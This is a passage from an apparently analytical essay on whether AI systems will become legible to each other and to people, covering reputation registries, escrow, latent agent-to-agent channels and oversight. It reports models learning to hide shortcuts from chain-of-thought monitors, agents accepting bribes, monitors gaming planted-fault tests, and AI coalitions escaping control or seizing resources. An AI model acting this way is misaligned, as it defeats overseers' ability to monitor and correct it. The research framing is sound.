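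However, people don't reliably draw the necessary inference. When Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a simple disclosure game in the laboratory, senders revealed good numbers and withheld worse ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. In 2000, Alan Mathios found a similar pattern in American salad dressings. Before the law required nutrition labels, every low-fat dressing had one, and most of the fattier ones did not. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell once they had to carry labels, so the lack of labels had been helping them sell. AI systems may reason about silence more carefully than shoppers do, but that doesn't help when the silence has an innocent explanation.

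Unravelling can also fail because disclosure hurts the seller. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyzes cases in which a party that learns everything about its counterpart would offer it only enough to keep it from walking away. For example, a company that proves it can do a job for $60,000 may get an offer of $60,000. In some equilibria, the party with private information ends up worse off than if it could prove nothing.

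### Agents that disclose on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a way around this, in which an agent reveals private information only if the other side has committed to how it will use it. They adapt an example from research on the causes of war. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could admit inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could then attack.

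Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war costs each side 10. Country 2 would win 60% of the time if it is strong and 20% if it is weak, so it can expect 50 from fighting if strong and 10 if weak. If country 1 thinks there is only a 20% chance that country 2 is strong, its best offer is 10. Country 2 accepts if it is weak and goes to war if it is strong.

The strong country would like to avoid war, but proving its strength would only get it an offer of 50, which is no better than fighting. If country 1 then attacked the weak point and did 20 in damage, the strong country would be left with 30, so it keeps the inspectors out.

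Now suppose country 2 can commit to admitting inspectors if and only if country 1 has committed to offering a strong opponent 60 and leaving the weak point alone. If both make these commitments, a strong country 2 gets 60 instead of 50, and country 1 gets 40 instead of the 30 it could expect from war. A weak country 2 still gets 10.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with commitments of this kind, any efficient outcome can occur in equilibrium if it gives each party at least what it could secure while the others punished it and withheld their own information from it. The result depends on this withholding. In an earlier framework, agents disclosed unconditionally, so the punishers had already revealed their information to the offender.

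They also show how programs could do this by simulating each other, even when there are more than two of them. All the programs read the same random signal, which makes them stop simulating and cooperate at the same time. A program can't work out from the signal how deep in the chain of simulations it is, so it can't behave well only in simulations.

Stopping at random lets a cheat gain a little. If the programs stop with probability 5% at each level, a cheat can gain at most about 11% of the largest payoff in the game, and this falls to about 2% if the probability is 1%.

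DiGiovanni and Clifton present this as an ideal that no current AI system or human institution can reach. An agent would have to show that the code it shares is the code that controls it, and published weights have the same problem. Sharing the code might also reveal the private information before any commitment takes effect. They suggest separating an agent's strategy code from its private information, or putting copies of both agents in a sealed box where they can read each other completely. The copies would report only what the commitments allow, and the box would delete its contents if either tried to send out anything else.

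Such a box works only if the copies understand what they read. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing a model's source code may be impractical, and that agents' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton similarly argue that a neural network's commitments may be buried in its weights, and that separately trained networks might be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated beforehand. Foreign companies in New York had to restate their accounts in terms American investors already knew, but AI developers have no such common standard for describing what a network is committed to do.

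## Reputation and escrow in markets of AI agents

People trade with strangers without knowing how their minds work. They rely on the prospect of repeat business, on the seller's reputation, or on a third party that holds the money until the goods arrive. AI systems could do the same. The more of the gains from cooperation they can get this way, the less reason they have to become legible.

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (2 each for cooperating, 0 each for defecting, and 3 against −1 when one side exploits the other) show what repeated dealing can achieve. Suppose that after each deal there is a chance δ that A and B meet again, and that each stops cooperating for good once the other has defected. If both keep cooperating, each can expect

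2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

A system that defects gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. So cooperation holds if 2 / (1 − δ) is at least 3, which means

δ ≥ (3 − 2) / (3 − 0) = 1/3

A one-in-three chance of another deal is enough, and neither side has to know anything about the other's goals.

If A and B will deal only once, each can give a third party a deposit, d, which it loses if it defects. Defecting then yields 3 − d against a cooperator and −d against a defector. If d is above 1, these are less than the 2 and −1 that cooperating would yield, so each side does best by cooperating whatever the other does. This works only if the third party is honest and can tell when somebody has broken the deal.

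### Traders who warned each other

A trader that cheats a partner it may never meet again can still lose business if its other partners hear about it. In 1989, the economic historian Avner Greif described an example among the Maghribi traders, a group of eleventh-century Jewish merchants who shipped goods around the Mediterranean and relied on agents in distant ports to sell them. An agent could easily have kept some of the money. Greif argued from surviving letters that the merchants passed on news of dishonest agents, and that all of them refused to employ anyone who had cheated one of them.

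Suppose an agent had a 10% chance of working for the same merchant again, but a 90% chance of working for some member of the group. If the merchants hadn't shared news, he would have gained by cheating, because 10% is less than a third. Because they did share it, cheating one merchant would have put the 90% chance at risk, and he would have lost more than he gained.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the traders also relied on courts, which Greif disputed. Either way, the merchants knew who they were dealing with and heard about an agent from people who had really done business with him. AI agents on the open internet start with neither advantage. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes them as having "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

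### A public registry of agents

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a way to give agents a reputation. Their standard uses blockchains, which are public records that many computers maintain together, and it went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. It has three parts:

- **The identity registry** gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes the agent's services.
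- **The reputation registry** stores ratings from clients.
- **The validation registry** is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a validator that repeats the job and risks a deposit on its verdict.

De Rossi and colleagues wanted security to increase with the stakes, from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026:

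| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers that appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

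The validation registry, which was meant for high stakes, was not yet running on any of the three.

The researchers counted reviewers as coordinated if their accounts received their first money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, but the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents.

Faking a reputation costs very little. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open a new account and rate from there. One top rating, which cost $0.0027 on Base, was enough to lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. Destroying a reputation is just as easy, because the system accepts almost any number as a rating. The agent with the most ratings had an average of 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

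The designers had expected some of this. A version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* that required agents to authorize their reviewers already warned that fake reviewers could inflate scores. The designers hoped that other services would work out which reviewers to trust, but in May, Xiong and colleagues found no such services in place.

The registry has grown much larger since then, but the ratings don't seem much more informative. Around the start of December 2026, the monitoring site ASPERN counted about 2.36 million registrations across a larger set of blockchains. Ten accounts had written 34% of the 911,582 ratings it read, and 92% of rated agents had only one reviewer.

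These are weaknesses of a young and very open design, and several have known remedies. Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting only ratings that refer to a real payment, using the median rating instead of the average, limiting the influence of each group of related accounts, and making reviewers risk more money when their ratings matter more. The system also hasn't been seriously tested, because the median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments and so few agents had a reputation worth protecting.

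### A market among colleagues

In one experiment, agents traded successfully without any such registry. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted, and then an agent with a $100 budget wrote listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

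No agent had to prove anything about its goals, but the owners were colleagues who met to swap the goods. A seller who kept both the money and the snowboard would have had to face the buyer at work. The experiment shows that agents can find good deals and agree on terms. It provides little evidence about whether they would keep their promises to strangers, because the owners' relationships with each other ensured that the deals were honored.

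It also revealed a weakness of ratings, since clients can't use them to warn others about losses they never noticed. In two parallel runs of the market, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Across all the runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

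### Escrow and the party that judges the work

Agents with no reputation can use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the work is done. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard procedure:

1. The client describes a job, chooses an agent to do it, names an evaluator and sets a deadline.
2. The client pays the agreed price into a program on the blockchain.
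3. The agent submits its work.
4. If the evaluator accepts the work, the program pays the agent. If the evaluator rejects it, the program refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the deadline, the client can get the money back.

The program protects the money from both parties, much like a readable delegate. But the evaluator's decision is final, and Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes. A participant in an online discussion of *ERC-8183* described a fraud in which the agent and the evaluator are secretly the same party. The evaluator approves work that was never done, the agent gets paid, and the public record looks like that of any successful job.

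The standard also lets the client act as the evaluator, which creates the opposite risk. The client could use the work, reject it and take the refund. Either way, the escrow is only as reliable as the evaluator. A program can be the evaluator only when it can check the result, as it can with a mathematical proof.

### Where the substitutes fail

Reputation works only if cheaters can't easily escape their records. An agent that gains more by cheating than it spends on returning under a new name will cheat every time. In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in online markets and concluded that newcomers have to start with worse terms, which makes starting again unattractive but also penalizes honest newcomers. Another remedy is to tie agents to lasting identities. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that Cerf, one of the internet's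 founders, is joining a project to do this.

Unlike a human trader, an AI agent can be copied, and each copy can have its own reputation. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes an agent that its owner runs on three blockchains, with a separate identity and score on each and nothing in the public records to connect them. If one copy cheats, the other two keep their good scores. One identity can also cover different models over time, because an ERC-8004 identity belongs to an account rather than to a model. An owner can replace the model behind a good score, or sell the identity.

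Markets could instead treat all copies of a model as one trader, which makes some sense because similar agents often behave alike. Anthropic found that when its agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could talk to each other, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment. But two copies with different instructions may behave very differently, so a shared record could punish honest owners for what others did with the same model. If the record does predict behavior well, the copies may also defect together, and their partners would all discover at the same time that they were wrong to trust the model.

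The end of a relationship is another weak point. If both sides know which deal is their last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. The deal before it then can't affect what happens in the last one, so they have no reason to cooperate there either, and so on back to the first deal. An uncertain end avoids this, but an owner may know well in advance when it will retire an agent.

An unusually large deal can have the same effect as a final one. At δ = 0.9, an agent that cheats loses future deals worth 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18. Cheating on a deal k times the usual size brings an extra k, so the agent gains by cheating on any deal more than 18 times the usual size. A mimic could therefore behave honestly in hundreds of small deals to get a large one and cheat on it.

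Partners also have to discover the cheating. If they detect each breach with probability p, the two conditions become δ ≥ 1 / (1 + 2p) and d > 1 / p:

| Chance of detecting a breach | Chance of another deal must be at least | Deposit must be more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 33% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 83% | 10 |
| 1% | 98% | 100 |

Late delivery is obvious, but a buyer may never learn that an agent copied its confidential data. If the chance of detection is 1%, the deposit has to be a hundred times what the agent would gain by cheating in order to deter it. Many agents couldn't afford that, and honest ones might refuse to risk that much when a judge could make a mistake.

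### Arbitrators and chains of trust

Leskelä suggests that AI systems could jointly build an arbitrator if they can't read each other and these simpler methods aren't enough. The arbitrator would have far more computing power than any of them, and it would examine each party and report whether that party means to keep its commitments. It would not have to punish anyone, and it would probably have no goals of its own. Because all the parties would watch its construction, none of them could easily bias it.

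It is unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be than the systems it examines. Leskelä points out that no human could look at a snapshot of a salamander's brain and predict its next action, although human brains are vastly larger. The arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on a system's history and on small inconsistencies in its behavior. It would also have to keep growing as those systems became more capable.

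All of this could take more resources than the deals bring in. Suppose ten equal systems would each gain 3% of their resources from deals the arbitrator makes possible. Together they could spend at most 30% of one system's resources on it, which is too little to build an arbitrator as large as even one of them. A thousand such systems could build one 30 times as large as any member. So an arbitrator is a more realistic option for a large population than for a few powerful rivals. Leskelä suggests that the systems might need it only for an early, unstable period, by the end of which they would have made most of the valuable commitments.

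The arbitrator doesn't entirely remove the need for legibility, because the parties have to know that it is honest. Checking a system during construction may be easier than inspecting a finished one, as Dai argued about joint successors. But the arbitrator would be much more capable than the parties checking it.

Leskelä's other proposal relies on trust that already exists. Suppose A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a long history together. A and C can't read each other, but they can make an agreement through B. Longer chains could connect many systems, and agents could sell their services as go-betweens or examiners. In a similar draft standard from Ethereum, agents publish endorsements of each other, and a program looks for a path of endorsements between two strangers. An agent can also refuse to rely on another agent, whatever others think of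 that agent.

Trust weakens along such a chain. If each link is 95% reliable and the links fail independently, a chain of five is only 77% reliable. The go-betweens also have their own interests. If B's word is enough to secure a very large deal between A and C, C may be able to pay B more for a false assurance than B would lose by giving it. Leskelä considers the whole approach a rough sketch with a shaky connection to realistic scenarios.

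### When everyone can see the bribes

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) tested what happens when agents can pay the party that is supposed to keep them honest. They ran 4,320 games, each with five AI agents and 15 rounds. In each round, every agent got 10 points and decided how many to put into a shared pool. Each point in the pool returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every agent, depending on the game. The group therefore earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each agent earned more by keeping its own points.

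One agent was the leader and could fine the others. In most of the games, the others could offer the leader payments with a private note attached. In some, the researchers also planted an agent that never contributed and offered the leader one point per round. Half the games had a public record of past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and fines.

In games with payments, publishing this record changed the group's earnings as follows. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant:

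| Leader's instructions | GPT-5.6 Luna, no planted cheat | Claude Haiku 5.5, no planted cheat | GPT-5.6 Luna, planted cheat | Claude Haiku 5.5, planted cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise its own earnings | −7.3% | +3.7%* | −15.2% | −4.5% |
| Also maximise the group's earnings | −1.5%* | +0.8%* | −12.4% | −6.1% |
| Put the group's earnings first | −2.0%* | +9.1% | −3.5%* | −8.6% |

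Publishing the record clearly helped in only one of the twelve cases, and it did clear harm in six.

The two models failed in different ways. GPT-5.6 Luna leaders were lenient with agents that paid them. Without a public record or a planted cheat, self-interested leaders fined non-contributors who had offered nothing 7.7 points on average, and those who had offered a payment 1.8. Even leaders told to put the group first were lenient in this way. When the record was public, the other agents could see that bribes worked, and they offered more of them.

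Claude Haiku 5.5 agents almost never offered bribes, but their leaders often imposed fines whose damage outweighed the benefit of the extra contributions. When a public record revealed a planted cheat, the other agents generally contributed less, even though the leader was fining the cheat.

This is weaker evidence against reputation than the paper's title suggests. The agents could not leave the group, choose their partners or replace the leader, so they could do little about the misconduct they saw in the record. A Maghribi merchant who heard about a dishonest agent could hire someone else. The researchers also made the agents' contributions and the leader's decisions public at the same time, so it is hard to tell which disclosure caused the harm. They suggest testing each separately.

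The experiment does show a weakness in any arrangement that relies on an enforcer with its own interests. Leskelä's arbitrator would avoid this weakness if it had no other goals, but the parties would need strong evidence of that before trusting it with a large deal.

### Why mergers are harder to secure

In a merger, several of these failures occur together. The joint successor replaces both systems, so neither has future business to lose. A breach may also be impossible to detect in time. If A has hidden a copy of itself or planted a flaw in the successor's goal, B may no longer exist when the effects appear. The hidden copy can then operate under a new name with a clean record.

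Deposits don't help much either. Suppose A and B each own 100 units of resources, and A could secretly make the successor serve only A's goal. A would then gain control of B's 100, so its deposit would have to be worth more than 100 to deter this. But A owns only 100, and it has to give all of that to the successor. Even if A could find a larger deposit, the holder would have to be strong enough to keep it from a successor that commands 200, and no such holder exists when only two powerful systems are left.

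The share of the gains that substitutes can secure, *a* in the earlier inequality, therefore varies greatly from one deal to another. Suppose a system could gain 10% from cooperation, with 8% coming from ordinary trade and 2% from mergers and similar deals. If substitutes secure 90% of the gains from trade and none of the gains from mergers, perfect legibility adds 0.8% + 2% = 2.8%. If the system would lose 4% by redesigning itself, it should stay opaque. With 2% from trade and 8% from mergers, legibility adds 8.2%, and redesign is worthwhile. The case for redesign thus depends mainly on how much AI systems could gain by merging, and there is no good estimate of that.

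## Readable to other AI systems or readable to people

Even if mergers proved valuable enough to make AI systems redesign themselves, the new designs might be legible only to other AI systems. A peer, meaning another AI system of similar ability, would check whether a deal is safe, while an overseer, meaning a person or human institution responsible for the system, would check whether the system is under control. Dai's argument is about peers, so the designs it predicts would help overseers only if people could read them too. Recent work on language models gives some reason to doubt that they could.

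### Agents that skip the text

Teams of language models usually work by writing to each other. One model plans, another criticises the plan, a third carries it out, and a person can read the whole exchange. But a model writes slowly, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the text leaves out most of what the model has computed. So researchers have begun to let models pass their internal states to each other instead. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of this work, counts more than fifteen methods.

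In the method that Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) present in *Cache-to-Cache*, one model passes another its key-value cache, which a language model builds up as it reads. For every token, each layer of the network stores two lists of numbers. The key affects how much attention later tokens pay to this one, and the value is the information they take from it. The method works as follows:

1. Both models read the same question, and each builds its own cache.
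2. A small translator network converts the first model's cache into a form the second can use and adds it to the second model's cache.
3. The second model answers using the combined cache. The first model writes nothing.

The researchers train only the translator, so neither model changes. On one test, the first model took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message, while combining the caches took 0.09 seconds. In one pairing, a written message lowered the second model's score from 38% to 32%, while the cache raised it from 38% to 43%.

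LatentMAS, described in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), also removes the words from each agent's own thinking. Normally a model turns the output of its last layer into a token, then reads that token as its next input. In LatentMAS, the model reads the output directly. After up to 80 such steps, the agent passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes an answer. The last layer's output is a list of a thousand or more numbers, so it can hold more information than a token, which is a single choice from a fixed vocabulary. Zou and colleagues calculate that one step could replace up to 471 tokens, under an assumption about how models represent concepts.

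Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested trained links of a similar kind in three differently organised teams. Compared with the same models exchanging text, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Text written | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cache-to-Cache | 3.1 to 5.4 points higher | None by the first model | 1.5 to 14 times as fast |
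| LatentMAS, agents in a chain | 2.8% higher | 71% less | 4 times as fast |
| LatentMAS, specialists reporting to one agent | 4.6% higher | 84% less | 4.3 times as fast |
| Links tested by Huzaifa and colleagues | 2.4 to 7.9 points higher | 30% to 53% less | 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast |

The savings in time and text are fairly convincing, although the figure of 14 comes from a model that often failed to follow its instructions and wrote at great length. The accuracy gains are less convincing, because all the models were small and some of the gains were tiny. On one 30-problem mathematics competition, LatentMAS solved about one more problem than the team that used text.

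It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from communication. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, replaced the message about each problem with one about a different problem. Messages about the right problem raised a small model's score on hard mathematics questions by 15 points, but messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3. On easier questions the score hardly changed overall, because receiving any message lowered it by 6.2 points and the relevant content raised it by 5.2. The results of Fu and colleagues fit this pattern. Their receiving model averaged 37% alone, 46% when paired with a copy of itself, and 48% with a different model, so most of the improvement didn't require a second model's knowledge.

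These agents are not fully legible to each other either. They share an owner and a task, and a cache contains a model's interpretation of a text, which is different from what the model would pursue across all situations. A rival could also send a misleading cache. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) notes that earlier papers mainly showed that such channels work, and it studies the case where some of the agents are malicious.

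But the experiments show how a search for better coordination can favor a channel that people can't read. The text-based teams took about four times as long as LatentMAS and wrote three to six times as much. A company that insists on text so that people can follow the work would accept the extra time and output, and its competitors might not. So the cost of legibility, c in the earlier inequality, can be high for legibility to people even when a channel that peers can use saves resources.

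Overseers would still have some ways to check what the agents share. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that converts the agents' internal thoughts into readable text, and an overseer could presumably give the same cache to another copy of the receiving model and ask it what the cache contains. These methods would probably catch ordinary mistakes. They protect less well against agents that are trying to hide something, because a translation can leave things out and the reader has nothing to compare it with.

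The channel can also undo safety measures that people have already checked. Huzaifa and colleagues trained their links only on harmless data and left the agents themselves unchanged, yet the teams complied more with harmful requests. A two-agent team's compliance score rose from 4.4 out of 100 with text to 31.1 with links, possibly because the training rewarded answering and did nothing to preserve refusals. An overseer who had approved each agent separately would have missed the problem.

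### Training that drives reasoning out of sight

People also rely on text to follow what a single model is doing. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI system can read it. Reading this text is much easier than analyzing the network's weights. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), co-written by researchers from several competing AI companies, calls the ability to monitor models this way a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

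An accident at Google in 2026 shows why they call it fragile. According to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. It was a small training run that did not contribute to any released model:

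| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought shortcuts were becoming much rarer. If the signs in the solutions fairly reflect the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

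OpenAI had found the same pattern in 2025. In *CoT Monitoring*, light training against bad reasoning made agents both more capable and better behaved, but under heavy training they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. The paper suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some of the improvement to keep the reasoning informative. But training doesn't always make reasoning less informative, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier evidence as inconsistent.

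Models may also reason less in text because developers find internal reasoning efficient. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a news report that OpenAI's Astra model does a limited amount of its reasoning internally. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worried that developers would expand this until almost none of a model's reasoning was visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving the ability to monitor reasoning was a core goal of the company's research.

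Deals between AI systems could create pressure similar to that in Google's run, although no rival AI system caused the problem there. If partners read each other's reasoning and refused to deal with any system that mentioned betrayal, they would screen out only the betrayers that revealed their intentions. The practice would produce mimics for the same reason that Google's penalty produced unmentioned shortcuts. Partners might respond by inspecting internal states instead, and people who could read only text would lose the evidence they had shared with the AI systems.

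### Who can read the system

Legibility to peers and legibility to overseers can combine in four ways:

| | People can read it | People can't read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other AI systems can read it | AI systems can make deals that need proof, and people can check the terms | AI systems can make the same deals, and people don't know the terms |
| Other AI systems can't read it | People can check the system, but rivals have to rely on substitutes | Nobody can check the system's goals, as with today's large networks |

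A capable AI system could presumably read anything that people can, if it had the same access. The bottom-left combination, readable to people but not to other AI systems, therefore depends less on a system's design than on who may inspect it. A company could show a network only to the people who oversee it, perhaps to prevent the kind of collusion between agents that *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* warns about.

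Competition for deals pushes systems toward the top row, where other AI systems can read them, but not toward either column. In the right-hand column, where people can't read them, AI systems would gain everything that Dai expects from cooperation, but people would be no better informed than they are now.

### A shutdown switch as an obstacle to merging

Dai thinks the pressure to merge would also work directly against human control. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* considers AI systems that are corrigible, meaning that people can shut down or change them and any successors they build. Suppose A is corrigible and B is not. If A's overseers keep their power over the joint successor, they could use B's resources against B's goal. If they don't, A has escaped their control by merging. Dai concludes that such a merger seems impossible, as does one between two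 systems that answer to different people in different ways.

B may refuse to merge even if it thinks interference is unlikely. Suppose merging would increase what B can achieve by 10%, but B would lose everything if A's overseers later rewrote the successor. B does better by staying out if it thinks the chance of a rewrite is above about 9%, since 1.1 × 0.91 is roughly 1. If other systems merge freely and grow stronger, corrigible systems such as A fall behind.

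The argument leaves some room for human control. Two systems that are corrigible in the same way could still merge, so developers could remove part of the disadvantage of corrigibility by agreeing on a common standard. Systems that can't merge can still trade, and readable delegates, reputation and escrow already secure some of the gains from trade. The pressure also depends on AI systems being free to merge. As long as people own and control the systems, an uncorrigible system's reluctance to merge with a corrigible one doesn't matter much, and the owners have reason to prefer a system they can switch off.

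B might accept a successor that people can inspect but not rewrite. Preventing rewrites would give the successor only limited protection, though, because people who found something alarming would look for a way to stop it, and B would know this before it merged.

### Whether AI systems would still need laws

Robin Hanson hoped people could do well without controlling AI systems. He compared the future to choosing a country to retire in, where retirees have few skills to sell and mainly need the residents to respect their property. If machines use the same laws with people as among themselves, they have their own reasons to maintain those laws, and people could live comfortably on what they own. Hanson therefore wanted today's legal institutions to survive into the age of AI.

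Dai replied that this effort would probably be futile, because systems able to merge would not need such laws. He added that a comfortable retirement for humanity could still waste most of what the future might contain.

His reply is strongest if nearly all powerful systems merge, but the evidence so far suggests that this kind of deal is the hardest to secure. If several blocs remained that could not read each other, they would still need rules about property and contracts. Hanson's argument also requires them to keep the same rules for people, but blocs that could verify each other's promises might prefer treaties that applied only to themselves.

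### Coalitions that people can't join

The economist James Miller, who also worked on AI systems that change their own utility functions, takes this possibility further. In a conversation with him, Hanson explained why groups seldom agree to seize everyone else's property. A group that killed everyone over 80 and shared out their wealth could not credibly promise to stop there, so its members would have to fear being next, as the French revolutionaries did. It might be safer for all to respect property.

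This depends heavily on trust. In a made-up example, a seizure would increase each member's wealth by 30%, but each member sees a 40% chance that the others will then turn on it and take everything. Its expected wealth after joining is 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78 times what it has now, so it refuses. If the chance of betrayal is only 5%, its expected wealth is 0.95 × 1.3 ≈ 1.24 times what it has now, so it joins.

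Miller fears that AI systems could lower that chance by rewriting their code so that none of them would ever want to turn on another, and proving to each other that they had done so. People could not change themselves this way, and they would also be awkward partners because they need the Earth kept in a condition that may not suit machines. For Miller, the worst case is therefore that reading AI systems remains too hard for people but becomes possible for powerful AI. The best case is that people learn to read them before any AI is strong enough to take over.

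Miller suggests that if people can't build AI systems they can read, perhaps they should make AI exceptionally hard to read, even for itself. Members of a coalition would then face the old problem of whether to trust each other. Opaque systems in power might stop anyone from building legible ones, because legible systems could coordinate better and would threaten them. That would reverse the selection pressure in Dai's argument.

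This plan has serious weaknesses. It would take away the tools people use to find ordinary faults, and a single developer who didn't take part could defeat it. Nobody knows how to make a network that stays unreadable to a far more capable reader. The members also might not need to read each other. They could build a new system to hold their weapons and enforce the agreement, checking it as they built it, as Dai proposed for joint successors. Miller offers deliberate opacity only as a last resort, and it makes sense only to someone who has given up on the alternatives.

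### How people might keep up

Alternatively, people could check the AI systems' proofs. Lean's proof checker is a fairly small program that works the same way whoever wrote the proof. If A and B exchanged a proof about their joint successor, people could run the checker on the same file without understanding how either system found the proof. Designs that are legible to other AI systems would then be somewhat legible to people too.

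For this to work, the AI systems have to rely on proofs and let people see them. There are few useful proofs about large networks so far, and two capable systems might be satisfied with evidence that only they can evaluate. People also have to be able to understand what the theorem says. An overseer can understand the claim "The successor will never use more than 40% of the power supply" and check it against the real world. A theorem that the successor's internal state always stays within a region described by a billion numbers could be just as reassuring to B but meaningless to people. An AI system that could choose the language of the theorem could therefore exclude people without hiding the proof.

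Overseers could also use trusted AI systems to read untrusted ones. *CoT Monitoring* found that a weaker model can monitor a stronger one by reading its written reasoning. To read internal states, the trusted system would need interpretability tools, which are not yet reliable enough. It must also be capable enough for the task and not side with the systems it inspects. Overseers can test its skill by planting faults and counting how many it reports, but a dishonest system that recognised the test could report those faults and ignore real ones.

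Using several readers helps only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent readers that each miss 10% of faults will all miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time, but three copies of one model with the same blind spot may still miss 10%. Since the best readers might all come from a few developers and be trained on similar data, 0.1% is probably too low.

The remaining option is for people to refuse to supply any AI system that won't let them inspect its agreements. They can do this because they own the chips, power plants and data centers that AI systems run on. People could require agents to communicate in text, or to provide a readable record that has been independently checked against what the agents exchanged. An AI system would accept these terms if what it got from people was worth more than the time and privacy it gave up.

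This assumes that people will insist on access even when a competitor offers to waive it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI safety, worried about this in response to the news about Astra, and suggested that laws might be needed to prevent a "race to the bottom" among AI companies. It also assumes that AI systems still need something from people. Miller's coalition would take the chips and power plants instead of bargaining for them, so people would have to secure their access before such a coalition could form.

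## Rules that reward verifiable systems with market access

Governments and large buyers could push companies toward readable AI designs even if deals between AI systems don't. If a company has to show how its product works before selling it, a readable design is worth money whether or not AI systems ever merge. People would be checking the design, so one that only other machines could understand would not meet the requirement. Aircraft makers and US lenders have worked under similar rules for decades.

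### Software that must pass before it flies

Regulators won't certify an airliner until its maker shows that the software works. Makers usually do this by following DO-178C, a standard that the aviation bodies RTCA and EUROCAE issued in late 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst that a failure could do:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
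| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every condition in every decision, separately |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

At level A, tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a decision with ten yes-or-no conditions, 11 well-chosen tests can be enough, whereas a proof can cover all 1,024 combinations.

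*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times more on verification than on the rest of development. But between 1992, when the previous version of the standard came out, and 2013, nobody attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements.

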